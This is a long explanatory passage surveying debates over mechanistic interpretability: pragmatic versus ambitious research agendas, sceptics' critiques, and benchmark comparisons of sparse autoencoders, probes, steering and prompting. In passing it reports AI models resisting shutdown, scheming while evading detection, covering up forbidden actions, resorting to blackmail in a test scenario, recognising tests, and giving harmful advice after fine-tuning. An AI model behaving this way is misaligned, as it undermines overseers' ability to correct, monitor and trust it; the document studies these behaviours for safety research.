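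Researchers can do without internals in a case like this because the model writes down the reasoning that matters, and because they can test the explanation's prediction by changing the prompt. Changing an instruction is an intervention, just as ablation and patching are, although it acts on the input. The team says it no longer believes that working with internals is inherently more rigorous.

The result fits confusion much better than a strong drive to survive, which should have overridden the new instruction at least occasionally. It doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying switched on that gives way to a firm order, or that the model complied because it recognised a test. However, the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. The DeepMind team couldn't study those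 models properly because OpenAI doesn't release their internals, but it speculates that they may treat the shutdown script as another coding puzzle.

Google DeepMind's companion piece describes the shutdown case as a first attempt at an easier version of the real problem. A model that misbehaves often and writes out its reasoning is easier to investigate than one that schemes while avoiding detection. The scheming model might misbehave only once in a very large number of conversations and write nothing incriminating, in which case reading its output and prompting it may not be enough.

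### Putting a limit on exploration

The team also runs exploratory projects, in which researchers follow their curiosity and look for a proxy task afterwards. In one of these, researchers found features in a language model that indicate whether the model knows facts about a person or thing. They then found that steering with these features affected whether the model said "I don't know". Many steering vectors could disrupt such answers, but the researchers had found these features without looking for anything related to refusing to answer, so the connection was some evidence that they had found something real.

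Researchers doing exploratory work can spend months on an interesting problem that leads nowhere. The team therefore recommends starting in a setting that looks useful from several points of view. One project used language models to search the training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro for odd behaviour, and found unusual expressions of emotion and signs that the model recognised tests. The team holds projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because their quirks may not carry over to the largest models. Gao's plan is nearly the opposite, as it would begin with a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1.

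Researchers should also decide in advance how long to explore. The DeepMind team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and suggests stopping every few days to ask what the big idea is. When the time is up, researchers look for a proxy task that their findings help with. If they can't find one, they can extend the period once or try another approach to the same problem. Some work, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer. The team says the two-week limit is mainly meant to make researchers consciously decide whether to continue, rather than carry on out of habit.

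### The change at Anthropic

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey described a similar change at the team that had done the most to promote full understanding. Much of its work has a horizon of 18 months at most. The team now mainly tries to catch misaligned behaviour that the model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, but it also continues basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

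Lindsey argues mainly from the needs of Anthropic's safety staff, who have to explain misbehaviour after it happens, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will shape later models. They also expect models' written reasoning to become a less reliable guide. Claude and other AI systems have already directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Investigators have to establish what the model was "thinking" and explain it to the public.

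This is nearly the same question DeepMind's team asked about shutdown, but Lindsey is less confident that reading the chain of thought will continue to answer it. The two positions are compatible, since under DeepMind's rule researchers also move on to internals when simpler methods fail. The shutdown investigation took place when models still wrote most of their reasoning down. If Lindsey is right about where models are heading, that will change, and researchers will have to study internals more often.

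The teams disagree most clearly about exploration. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey's group, then five people, liked to take a question that interested them, such as what a model's "assistant" character consists of, and try features, probes, steering and prefilled answers until they understood what was going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not especially helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team considers the group unusually successful at this and agrees that it has good reasons to work with looser limits, but doubts that those reasons apply to many other researchers. Both sides are relying on their own experience, because nobody has compared what similar teams discover under the two approaches.

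### Can researchers plan for a breakthrough?

Commenters on the DeepMind post argued at length about whether this way of choosing projects is bad for science. One argued that asking how each project will have an impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin, the commenter said, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had invented them, and things would have gone worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The commenter's broader complaint was that many AI safety researchers now look for modest reductions in risk and no longer aspire to the kind of understanding that could solve the problem. To the commenter, pragmatic interpretability seemed to be another step in that direction, though a more principled one than most.

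Another commenter replied that some people believe modest improvements can add up to a large reduction in risk. Most progress happens this way, so anyone who thinks this path could succeed should generally prefer it. Someone else cited the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that a paradigm gains its status by solving problems its practitioners regard as acute. On that view, proxy tasks help a field mature.

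A third commenter asked whether curiosity was a good guide, given that curious researchers had built the technology that everyone was now worried about. The original critic answered that the early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when it began to chase measurable performance with ever larger networks, but admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to the facts afterwards. The two also disagreed about strategy. The third commenter thought that the world now changes too fast for anyone to find good plans without careful reasoning about consequences, but also that people are very bad at such reasoning. The critic saw this as a reason to rely on something else.

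The examples from history are weak evidence. Newton and Darwin are famous because their work succeeded, and the argument leaves out the equally curious people who found nothing.

In its reply, the DeepMind team concedes that undirected science may produce the largest breakthroughs. It wants part of the field to continue with such work, though its members disagree about how much to do. It argues only that the next researcher should move towards pragmatism, because curiosity-driven work appeals to so many people that the field probably does too much of it. The team adds that the hard part is working out which ideas are the great ones.

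Whether a team should persist with one research direction or keep switching depends largely on how early a great idea shows promise. Suppose that one direction in 20 is great, and that a full year's work on a direction always reveals whether it is. A team that picks one and persists for a year has a 5% chance of finding a great idea. A team that switches every two weeks can try 26. If a great idea has a 50% chance of showing promise within two weeks, this team has a 48% chance of spotting at least one. If the chance is only 1%, the figure drops to about 1.3%, and persistence is the better policy. The two policies break even when the chance is about 4%. Two weeks is probably enough to find out whether a steering vector works, but the critic's worry is much more serious for a new theory of how networks compute.

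Whether the next researcher should move towards pragmatic work also depends on what other researchers are doing. DeepMind's team said in 2025 that it found it hard to tell whether too many people were working on ambitious reverse-engineering. Anthropic's team has since changed its priorities too, so the case for moving one more person towards pragmatism is weaker than it was, even for someone who accepts all of DeepMind's reasoning.

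### When metrics crowd out understanding

A critic writing in 2026 thinks the pragmatic programme is a trap even by its own standards. Interpretability research can succeed by teaching people something about how a model works, or by improving a result such as how often a monitor catches deception. It often achieves one without the other, since a method can improve the result without explaining anything, and a real discovery may not beat a simple baseline at any safety task. The critic expects the measured result to take priority whenever a team pursues both. Researchers who work with internals put in extra effort and then have to compete with people who just write a better prompt. The work that outperforms prompting survives, whether or not it taught anyone how the model works.

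The critic's main example is a recent tool that uses one language model to describe another model's activations in words. The tool's developers acknowledge that nobody can trace a description back to a specific part of an activation, and that descriptions might include structure that isn't there. For example, a description could include the model thinking about being tested when nothing in the activation represented that. The critic concludes that the tool doesn't provide a mechanistic explanation and may not be safe to rely on as a monitor.

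DeepMind's team had already answered part of this. It asks for comparisons with baselines when researchers claim to have a better method. A claim to understand something requires a nontrivial prediction that turns out to be right, but no comparison with a black-box method. This prediction test would also work on the tool that describes activations. If the tool describes a model as thinking about being tested, researchers can look for other signs of this or change the activation and see whether the model behaves differently.

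But the DeepMind team also says that most useful contributions to safety are currently about methods, because facts about today's models mostly won't carry over to future ones. Most projects would therefore still have to be compared with baselines, and a discovery about a current model would count mainly as evidence that the method behind it works. Gao has a point, because researchers could follow all of DeepMind's recommendations, get steadily better at their proxy tasks, and still know little more about how a language model works than when they started. The DeepMind team would accept that outcome if the tasks were good stand-ins for the problems of future models, but Gao would object that the researchers couldn't tell when their methods were about to fail.

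## The case that the effort is misdirected

Gao and the DeepMind team disagree about how to do interpretability research, but both want the field to remain substantial. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) want to scale it down. They would allow some exploration, but think AI safety planners should assume it will fail. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and helped develop a rival approach that the essay recommends.

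Sceptics tend to conflate three claims: that reverse-engineering large models can't work, that it hasn't produced much of use so far, and that the same people and money would do more good elsewhere. Each claim needs different evidence. A lack of useful results after ten years wouldn't prove that the method can't work, and even if it does work, the few researchers available may be more useful on other problems.

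### Could anyone hold the explanation in their head?

Hendrycks and Hiscott start from the study of complex systems, in which a great many weakly connected parts together behave in ways that a few of them don't. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a person neuron by neuron. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because many small influences affected the choice. If a neural network makes decisions the same way, there may be no step-by-step reasoning for researchers to recover.

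The essay also argues that a leading model is too large to summarize in a form people can use. Its weights take up terabytes, while a person can comfortably work with about a paragraph. If a paragraph captured what the model does, developers could presumably have built something far smaller. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in 2018, arguing that if simple rules were enough to determine whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago. A summary of the main patterns would also leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

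The size argument sets a higher standard for explanations than most people need. Suppose a full account of a one-terabyte model were a thousand times shorter than the model. It would be about 170 million words long, and someone reading eight hours a day would need almost four years to finish it. Nobody could keep all of that in mind, but an engineer could look things up in it. The answer to a single question can also be short if it leaves other parts of the model unexplained, as when Olah's group described a car detector as a combination of wheel and window detectors. Hinton is still right that this description doesn't explain how to recognise a wheel.

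Comparisons with other sciences are less one-sided than the essay suggests. Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks and apply the laws of physics to each, which is a mechanistic method at a coarser level than molecules. A change in a single gene causes sickle-cell disease. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Biologists have not given up, and Potts thinks AI researchers should be as ambitious. But biologists don't have a complete account of even one cell, so their example mostly supports hoping for useful partial knowledge.

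The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written debate between researchers, makes it with a scale for text prediction on which a model that uses only word frequencies scores 0 and GPT-4 scores 100. One participant estimated that GPT-3.5, GPT-4's weaker predecessor, would score about 98. An explanation of GPT-4 that scored 90 might therefore cover only what weaker models can already do and miss everything that makes GPT-4 more worrying. This participant thought explanations would have to reach about 99.

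Another participant, more hopeful about the field, found this compelling but doubted the threshold. Much of the difference that matters for safety may come from a few places where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 gets it wrong, and researchers could study those without explaining the rest. But the participant agreed that ruling out deception by listing every feature would require explaining something like 99.9%.

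Another reason for doubt is that danger may not be located in any particular part of a model. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) gives the example of a feature that responds to guns, which a harmless system may need in order to spot them. According to *The Story So Far*, the Astral Codex Ten overview, Anthropic later ran into a version of this problem when its researchers suppressed features for "security risk" and unsafe code in Claude Mythos, hoping to make the model less aggressive. It became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using those features in thoughts like "this is risky, so I shouldn't do it".

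A deceptive model may have no plan for auditors to find. Segerie quotes Hubinger, who compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model might likewise have no plan to seize power until it gets the chance. Some behaviour also depends on things outside the network. If a model looks up a recipe and follows it, a description of the network alone won't explain what it cooks.

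These arguments make it very doubtful that a list of features could show that a model is safe, but they are much weaker evidence that researchers can't explain particular misbehaviour. Although Anthropic's attempt to fix Mythos failed, the researchers learned more about what the features were for.

### The record so far

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and give five examples of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

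- Feature visualisation produces an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Typical images are abstract and strange, and many neurons are polysemantic.
- Saliency maps often looked convincing, but for one popular kind, the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so the maps could not have been showing what the network had learned.
- In BERT, an early language model from Google, the sentences that most activated one neuron had a clear pattern. When researchers used a different set of texts, the pattern vanished.
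- DeepMind researchers worked for months to find the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that were involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts did worse.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who ran that test at DeepMind, speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

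The list is a little unfair to mechanistic interpretability, since Olah introduced the term partly to distinguish his group's work from saliency maps. But the BERT and Chinchilla cases do illustrate a problem that people pointed out early. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that researchers relied too much on intuition and individual examples, and that this had already produced illusory progress.

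Stephen Casper, whose series of critical posts Segerie drew on, thinks that researchers made things too easy for themselves by choosing small models and simple tasks, putting in a great deal of expert labour, and showing the clearest examples. If a person can easily guess the mechanism, Casper argues, the task probably didn't need a neural network, so researchers learn little from success on such tasks about the failures that matter in advanced systems.

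Casper also objects to judging interpretability by a more lenient standard than other engineering. In 2023, researchers found strings of text that got past the safeguards of leading language models without interpreting any model's internals. Segerie suspects that the AI safety community would have been thrilled if interpretability researchers had achieved the same thing by studying circuits. The image generator Stable Diffusion used a very crude filter that blocked pictures too similar to any concept on a taboo list, and interpretability research had not produced a more convenient alternative.

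New research soon weakened one of Segerie's examples. Segerie doubted that anyone could learn radically new things from a network's internals, and pointed to research that had looked inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, for concepts that people already knew. Later in 2023, a team that included several of the same researchers found unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero and taught some of them to strong chess players. Casper considered this perhaps the most impressive interpretability research to date, and thought it had just about reached the standard of useful engineering.

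Potts thinks the field has a better record than its critics allow. In 2013, researchers built a record-setting image classifier using a new method for attributing a network's decisions. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer design behind most chatbots. Potts also counts the less formal analysis that led researchers to better ways for a model to track word order, which helped models handle much longer texts. A definition this broad covers almost any careful look at why a model fails, so it naturally makes the field look successful.

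On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. In 2025, a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, looked for the causes informally, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. That August, Potts wrote that there was still no success story and advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety". If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would put most of the near-term effort into attacking the model with difficult tests, while also investing seriously in interpretability for the long term.

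Since then, companies have begun to use these methods in real safety work. Anthropic used probes, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in words to examine Mythos. "Roughly nonexistent" therefore no longer describes their use, though using a method doesn't show that it beats the alternatives.

### Which level to study

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying a model's internals through representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons instead of in single neurons or circuits. Researchers typically find a direction that separates contrasting examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and use it as a probe or a steering vector. Hendrycks and Hiscott credit the approach with making models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less able to recall dangerous knowledge.

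Part of this dispute is about which level of a model to study. Sharkey and colleagues treat the choice between working bottom-up, from small components, and top-down, from high-level concepts, as one of several divisions within interpretability. Hendrycks is asking for a different mix of interpretability research if the field is defined broadly, and for work outside it if the field is defined narrowly. A funder who reads only the essay's title could easily cut both bottom-up and top-down research.

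The essay's main evidence for the top-down approach is that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. This shows that models have a lot of redundancy, but not which level explains their behaviour best, because understanding a redundant system can still require understanding its parts.

*SAE vs. RepE*, a post responding to the essay, asks why sparse autoencoders and representation engineering can't both be useful. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers turned down a model's features for Texas and turned up those for China, which changed the model's answer to a question about Dallas. A commenter noticed that the researchers had multiplied the Texas features by −2 and the China features by 8. If the features had cleanly separated the concepts, multiplying the Texas features by 0 should have been enough. The bottom-up method had found something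 real, but the features didn't correspond neatly to their labels.

High-level directions can mix concepts too. One that separates honest from dishonest answers may also track tone or confidence, and steering with it can change a model's behaviour without anyone learning why. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept this because they think developers can set safety objectives and engineer a model to meet them without a mechanistic explanation. Gao's worry about not knowing when a method will stop working applies fully to this plan.

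### Would the same people do more elsewhere?

Segerie makes the most direct case about opportunity cost. Nearly all the students in training courses Segerie had helped run started out interested in interpretability. At another course in June 2023, 14 of 16 final projects were about it. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, drew about three times as many participants as those on other subjects. Segerie thinks the subject attracts people because it is fascinating and suits anyone with a background in mathematics or machine learning, and admits to having sent too many people into it.

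Segerie would rather see more interpretability researchers test models for dangerous capabilities, attack models to find their weaknesses, or do the technical work that regulators need. Even a perfect understanding of a model would not stop people from misusing it, just as atomic bombs are still dangerous although physicists understand them very well. Segerie argues that enough coordination between governments and companies would ensure humanity's survival, but that no amount of interpretability could guarantee it.

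One commenter strongly disagreed with Segerie's post but conceded that junior researchers were probably overdoing interpretability. The commenter mainly objected that the post judged new scientific research the wrong way, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. A critic later said much the same about DeepMind's pragmatic programme. The commenter later added that Segerie had listed alternatives without really arguing that they were valuable. For example, the post asserts that two makers of educational videos have plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined, but gives no estimate for either. Segerie agreed that the positive case for governance was still missing and promised to make it in another post. Segerie also said that AI safety as a whole put too much into alignment, so the complaint was only partly about interpretability.

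The claim that researchers should leave interpretability for other work is the weakest-supported part of the sceptics' case, though it may well be true. Even if interpretability has disappointed, a researcher should move only if they would contribute more elsewhere, and someone excellent at studying networks may be poor at drafting regulations. The comparison also depends on how much one more person would add to each field, which can be little in a crowded field even if the field's total contribution is large.

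The field is not very big in absolute terms. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse-engineering models. Several sceptics would keep some of them, though none says how many. Segerie wants more than zero, and the participant who argued for the 99% threshold still called mechanistic interpretability "a reasonable bet to put some resources in".

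In 2025 Nanda told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had once seen a low chance of enormous benefits from mechanistic interpretability, but now saw a high chance of medium ones. Anyone who shares that view has less reason to fund a few very ambitious projects, and more reason to compare individual interpretability projects with ordinary safety work.

### False reassurance

Partly understanding a model could make people too confident that it is safe. Suppose a company will accept about a 1% chance that a model it releases is dangerous. Its newest model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so the company holds it back. The company then gets a scan that it believes catches 90% of dangerous models. The model passes, so the company puts the remaining risk at about 1% and releases the model. If the scan catches only half of dangerous models, the risk is about 5%. The scan did provide information,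 but the company would have been safer without it because it would not have released the model.

In his 2023 post *Barriers to mechanistic interpretability for AGI safety*, Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, calls the work of Olah's team brilliant but extremely early. He thinks that, for now, it does more to make companies like Anthropic look safe than to reduce the risk of extinction.

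There is good evidence, including the saliency maps and the BERT neuron, that interpretability can mislead the people who do it. The sceptics offer no evidence that a company has released a dangerous model because its internals looked fine, but it is easy to see how that could happen. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos's awareness of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. How reassuring that is depends on how much of the awareness was removed, and *The Story So Far* points out that nobody knows whether it was 1% or all of it. Anthropic also made its tests less obvious, which doesn't depend on knowing how well the suppression worked.

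Leading researchers have limited the danger somewhat by being frank. Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* warns from inside the field against the overconfidence that Segerie fears. It is unclear whether executives and politicians hear such warnings.

### Faster progress in AI capabilities

Understanding how models work can also help developers make them more powerful. Segerie cites the new architectures that came out of work on induction heads, which Potts lists among the successes. Potts sees better models as a benefit, but Segerie wants AI development to slow down and counts the same result as a harm.

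Segerie's other example is the logit lens, a method for reading a model's best guess at the next word from a layer before the last. If the guess is already settled, a developer can skip the remaining layers and save computing power. Researchers published a very similar way to make models faster, but their paper doesn't cite the logit lens, so they may have thought of it independently.

These cases show that the effect exists, but nobody in the debate has measured its size. One researcher quoted by Segerie had seen only two papers in which interpretability improved language models, both from the same laboratory, and thought most progress had come from scale and from trial and error. The researcher expected insight to become more valuable as models became too expensive for trial and error.

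This worry is hard to reconcile with the claim that interpretability has achieved almost nothing, since research that explains very little is unlikely to speed up AI by much. Segerie's version avoids the contradiction because the harm depends on future success. Segerie argues that once interpretability works well, using it to make a model faster will be easier than using it to make the model safe, because speed is easier to measure. Casper is more hopeful and expects the methods to favour defence, since removing a capability from a model should usually be easier than adding one, but has little confidence that the companies building the largest models would use the methods only for defence.

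## Do these methods beat simpler ones at detecting, steering and debugging?

The sceptics' claim that interpretability has achieved almost nothing is easier to test than their other claims, because researchers can compare an interpretability method with a simpler one on the same task. Since 2025 they have done this for three practical uses: detecting whether a text involves a given concept, steering what a model writes, and debugging a model that learned bad behaviour in training.

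### Detecting harmful requests

Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that sparse autoencoders did badly at detecting harmful intent, referring to a test that Smith and colleagues at DeepMind published in March 2025. The team wanted to tell from a model's activations whether a user was asking for help with something harmful, even when the user added a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's safeguards.

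The team chose the task partly because it expected autoencoders to do well. A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. The team expected a probe that uses only a few autoencoder features, each representing a recognisable concept such as danger or violence, to be less likely to do this and so to generalise better to unfamiliar data.

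The researchers trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some test prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capital letters. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.

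Linear probes on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't separate even the training examples. With about 20 features, they were nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

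Part of the problem was that the autoencoders had lost information. The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions instead of the real activations. This lowered the AUROC by 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, where the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty.

### Why lower reconstruction error hadn't helped

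The DeepMind team and others had spent much of 2024 making reconstructions more accurate. But reconstruction error weights each concept by how much it changes the activation, and a concept that matters a lot to people may change it very little. Suppose a model's activations have 100 units of variation, one of which comes from harmful intent. An autoencoder that reproduces everything except harmful intent has an error of 1. Another that preserves harmful intent but reproduces everything else slightly inaccurately might have an error of 5, which is five times worse by the usual measure, even though only this second autoencoder is useful for detecting harmful intent.

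Gao and colleagues cautioned that a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary. For example, the autoencoder might spread harmful intent over 20 features that each mostly represent something else. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. Newer autoencoders had lower errors with the same number of active features, but probes built on autoencoder features still didn't consistently beat baselines in difficult conditions.

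The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing research on improving autoencoders, though it kept them as a tool. It says this test alone would not have changed its mind, but other groups had reported similar disappointments with steering, other kinds of probing and removing knowledge from models. Most of the successes involved simple concepts, such as whether a piece of text is a search pattern in computer code. The team argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it would be easier to find tasks where they beat baselines.

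Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, questioned whether the test was fair, since even a perfect autoencoder might have lost. He argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, and that there was never a strong reason to expect this. The DeepMind team partly agrees, and says it is now much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have won.

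A commenter made the related point that the model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from ours, and called this concept "schmarmful intent", which agrees with ours 98% of the time. An autoencoder that found schmarmful intent would be working correctly, but a probe trained on people's labels would still match those labels better. The commenter suggested testing instead how well the methods predict whether the model will refuse the request, which seems a better test of whether autoencoders reveal how a model works internally. But a company that wants to block harmful requests needs to detect harmful intent as people understand it, and the linear probe did that best.

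### Five hundred concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts at a time, rather than on harmful intent alone. It used two layers each of Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The researchers took the concepts from existing labels for autoencoder features and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. They then tested how well each method detected the concept in new texts and steered the model into including it in answers to ordinary instructions.

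For steering, another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

Score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. An answer with 0 points for any of the three scores 0, so a method can't win by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the question. These are the averages over the four layers:

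| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three versions | not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

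Prompting means asking a language model whether a concept is present, or prefacing the user's request with an instruction to include the concept. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. The difference in means is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction to both detect and steer.

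The simple directions detected concepts best, and the autoencoders did badly. But the autoencoders' score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature instead of relying on its existing label, so many of the existing labels were evidently poor. The texts were also fairly easy to classify, since counting words alone scored 0.914. The results are therefore strong evidence that simple directions can detect concepts with a distinctive vocabulary, but much weaker evidence about subtle ones.

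The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A direction that detects a concept well can steer poorly because adding it may also change parts of the activation unrelated to the concept. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b, where a is the strength of the concept plus some noise, and b is the same noise alone. The best probe calculates a − b, which cancels the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding this direction to the activation raises a, but it also lowers b, which has nothing to do with the concept. The difference in means is (1, 0), because the noise averages out, so adding it changes only a.

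On average, prompting won easily at steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that this comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That explains the result, but the result is still relevant because anyone who wants a model to write about baseball can simply ask. The case for steering depends on situations where prompts are unreliable, for example because users can override them.

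### Why similar features steer differently

One reason autoencoder features steer badly is that their labels usually describe the texts that activate them rather than what they make the model do. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers described two features that both respond to the word "green" and raise the probability of green-related words. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

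The researchers could tell the two features apart by the later features each one connects to. The feature that mattered feeds a range of features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The second feeds features for writing colours as numerical codes. When the researchers asked the model for the numerical code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

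To see whether this works more generally, they put together ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group could change the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when given the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Adding the words that each feature promotes improved the score only to 0.446, while adding the later connections as well improved it to 0.355.

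So the usual way of labelling a feature barely helps predict which of several similar features will steer a model, and the features' connections help only modestly. The difference between similar features can matter for safety. Of several features related to desperation, only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a fictional scenario when researchers turned it up. Its connections suggested that it concerned acting out of desperation, while the others seemed to concern discussing desperation.

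Jørgensen and Hansen tried to improve the labels. They matched autoencoder features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts and kept at most the 50 best matches from each forum. In several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that scores about 0.6 on AxBench. The features still did worse than prompting. Because the researchers chose features that fitted their labels well, the result shows that an autoencoder contains some good steering directions, but not that it has one for any concept a developer needs.

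### Newer steering methods

By 2026 activation steering could beat prompting on part of AxBench, without autoencoders. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, examined what a prompt does to a model's activations. A prompt that asks for flattery, for example, changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They instead trained a small module to imitate the prompt:

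New activation = h + α · ReLU(h · w + b) · z

Here h is the original activation, z is the steering vector and α is the overall steering strength. The ReLU term, with learned parameters w and b, works like a probe that determines how much steering each token gets.

The best version, which steers at every layer, scored 0.871 on one layer's set of concepts for the smaller Gemma model, against 0.731 for prompting. For the larger model, it scored 1.120 against 1.075. With the smaller model's gain, the answers became noticeably less relevant. On a test of following formatting instructions, prompting the larger model still worked much better than the best steering method, at 86% to 72%. Combining prompting with steering reached 93%. That combination may be the most useful result for someone who just wants a model to follow instructions, though it made some models' text less coherent.

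*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) improves the difference in means instead. If most examples of a concept are about one topic, the difference in means will include that topic too. Their method removes directions along which other concepts also vary. When they deliberately drew about 90% of the examples from one topic, their method lost 12% of its score, while a version without this step lost 46%.

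Their method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task. It didn't beat prompting on AxBench. On Gemma 2 9B, it beat prompting at making answers truthful and informative (92 to 72 out of 100), expressing personality traits (82 to 70) and expressing emotions (89 to 77). But prompting was probably a weak baseline for truthfulness, because the prompted model scored lower than the same model with no steering (80). A better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

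These rankings also leave out much of what a developer would want to know. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench's only checks for side effects are whether the answers are fluent and follow instructions. A steering vector could pass both checks and still make the model easier to misuse.

### Finding a bad persona

Debugging is harder to score, because a researcher may not know at the start what is wrong. In 2025 researchers discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car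 advice told them to rob a bank.

To find the cause, the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and recorded how active each of 2.1 million autoencoder features was. They then tried steering with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, looking for ones that made the original model misbehave when turned up and made the fine-tuned models behave better when turned down. Finally, they read the texts that activated the ten features with the strongest effects.

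The most powerful feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. This suggests how such narrow training could have broad effects. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Further training can easily make bad car advice more likely by strengthening a villainous character, which also makes that character's other behaviour more likely.

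The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. When the researchers mixed bad examples into good training data, the feature became more active with only 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% on their test for misaligned answers. Misbehaviour became visible with 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code.

This is good evidence that the feature reveals something the 44-prompt test misses, but it doesn't show that an autoencoder was necessary. The researchers say they progressed faster with autoencoders than with simpler representation engineering, but they didn't measure the difference. A plain direction from misaligned to aligned models might have given a warning just as early. Reading the chain of thought would also have given a clue, since reasoning models with the same problem sometimes wrote about having a "bad boy persona".

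Fine-tuning repaired the misaligned model without interpretability. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues note that their investigation was relatively easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour and could reproduce it at will.

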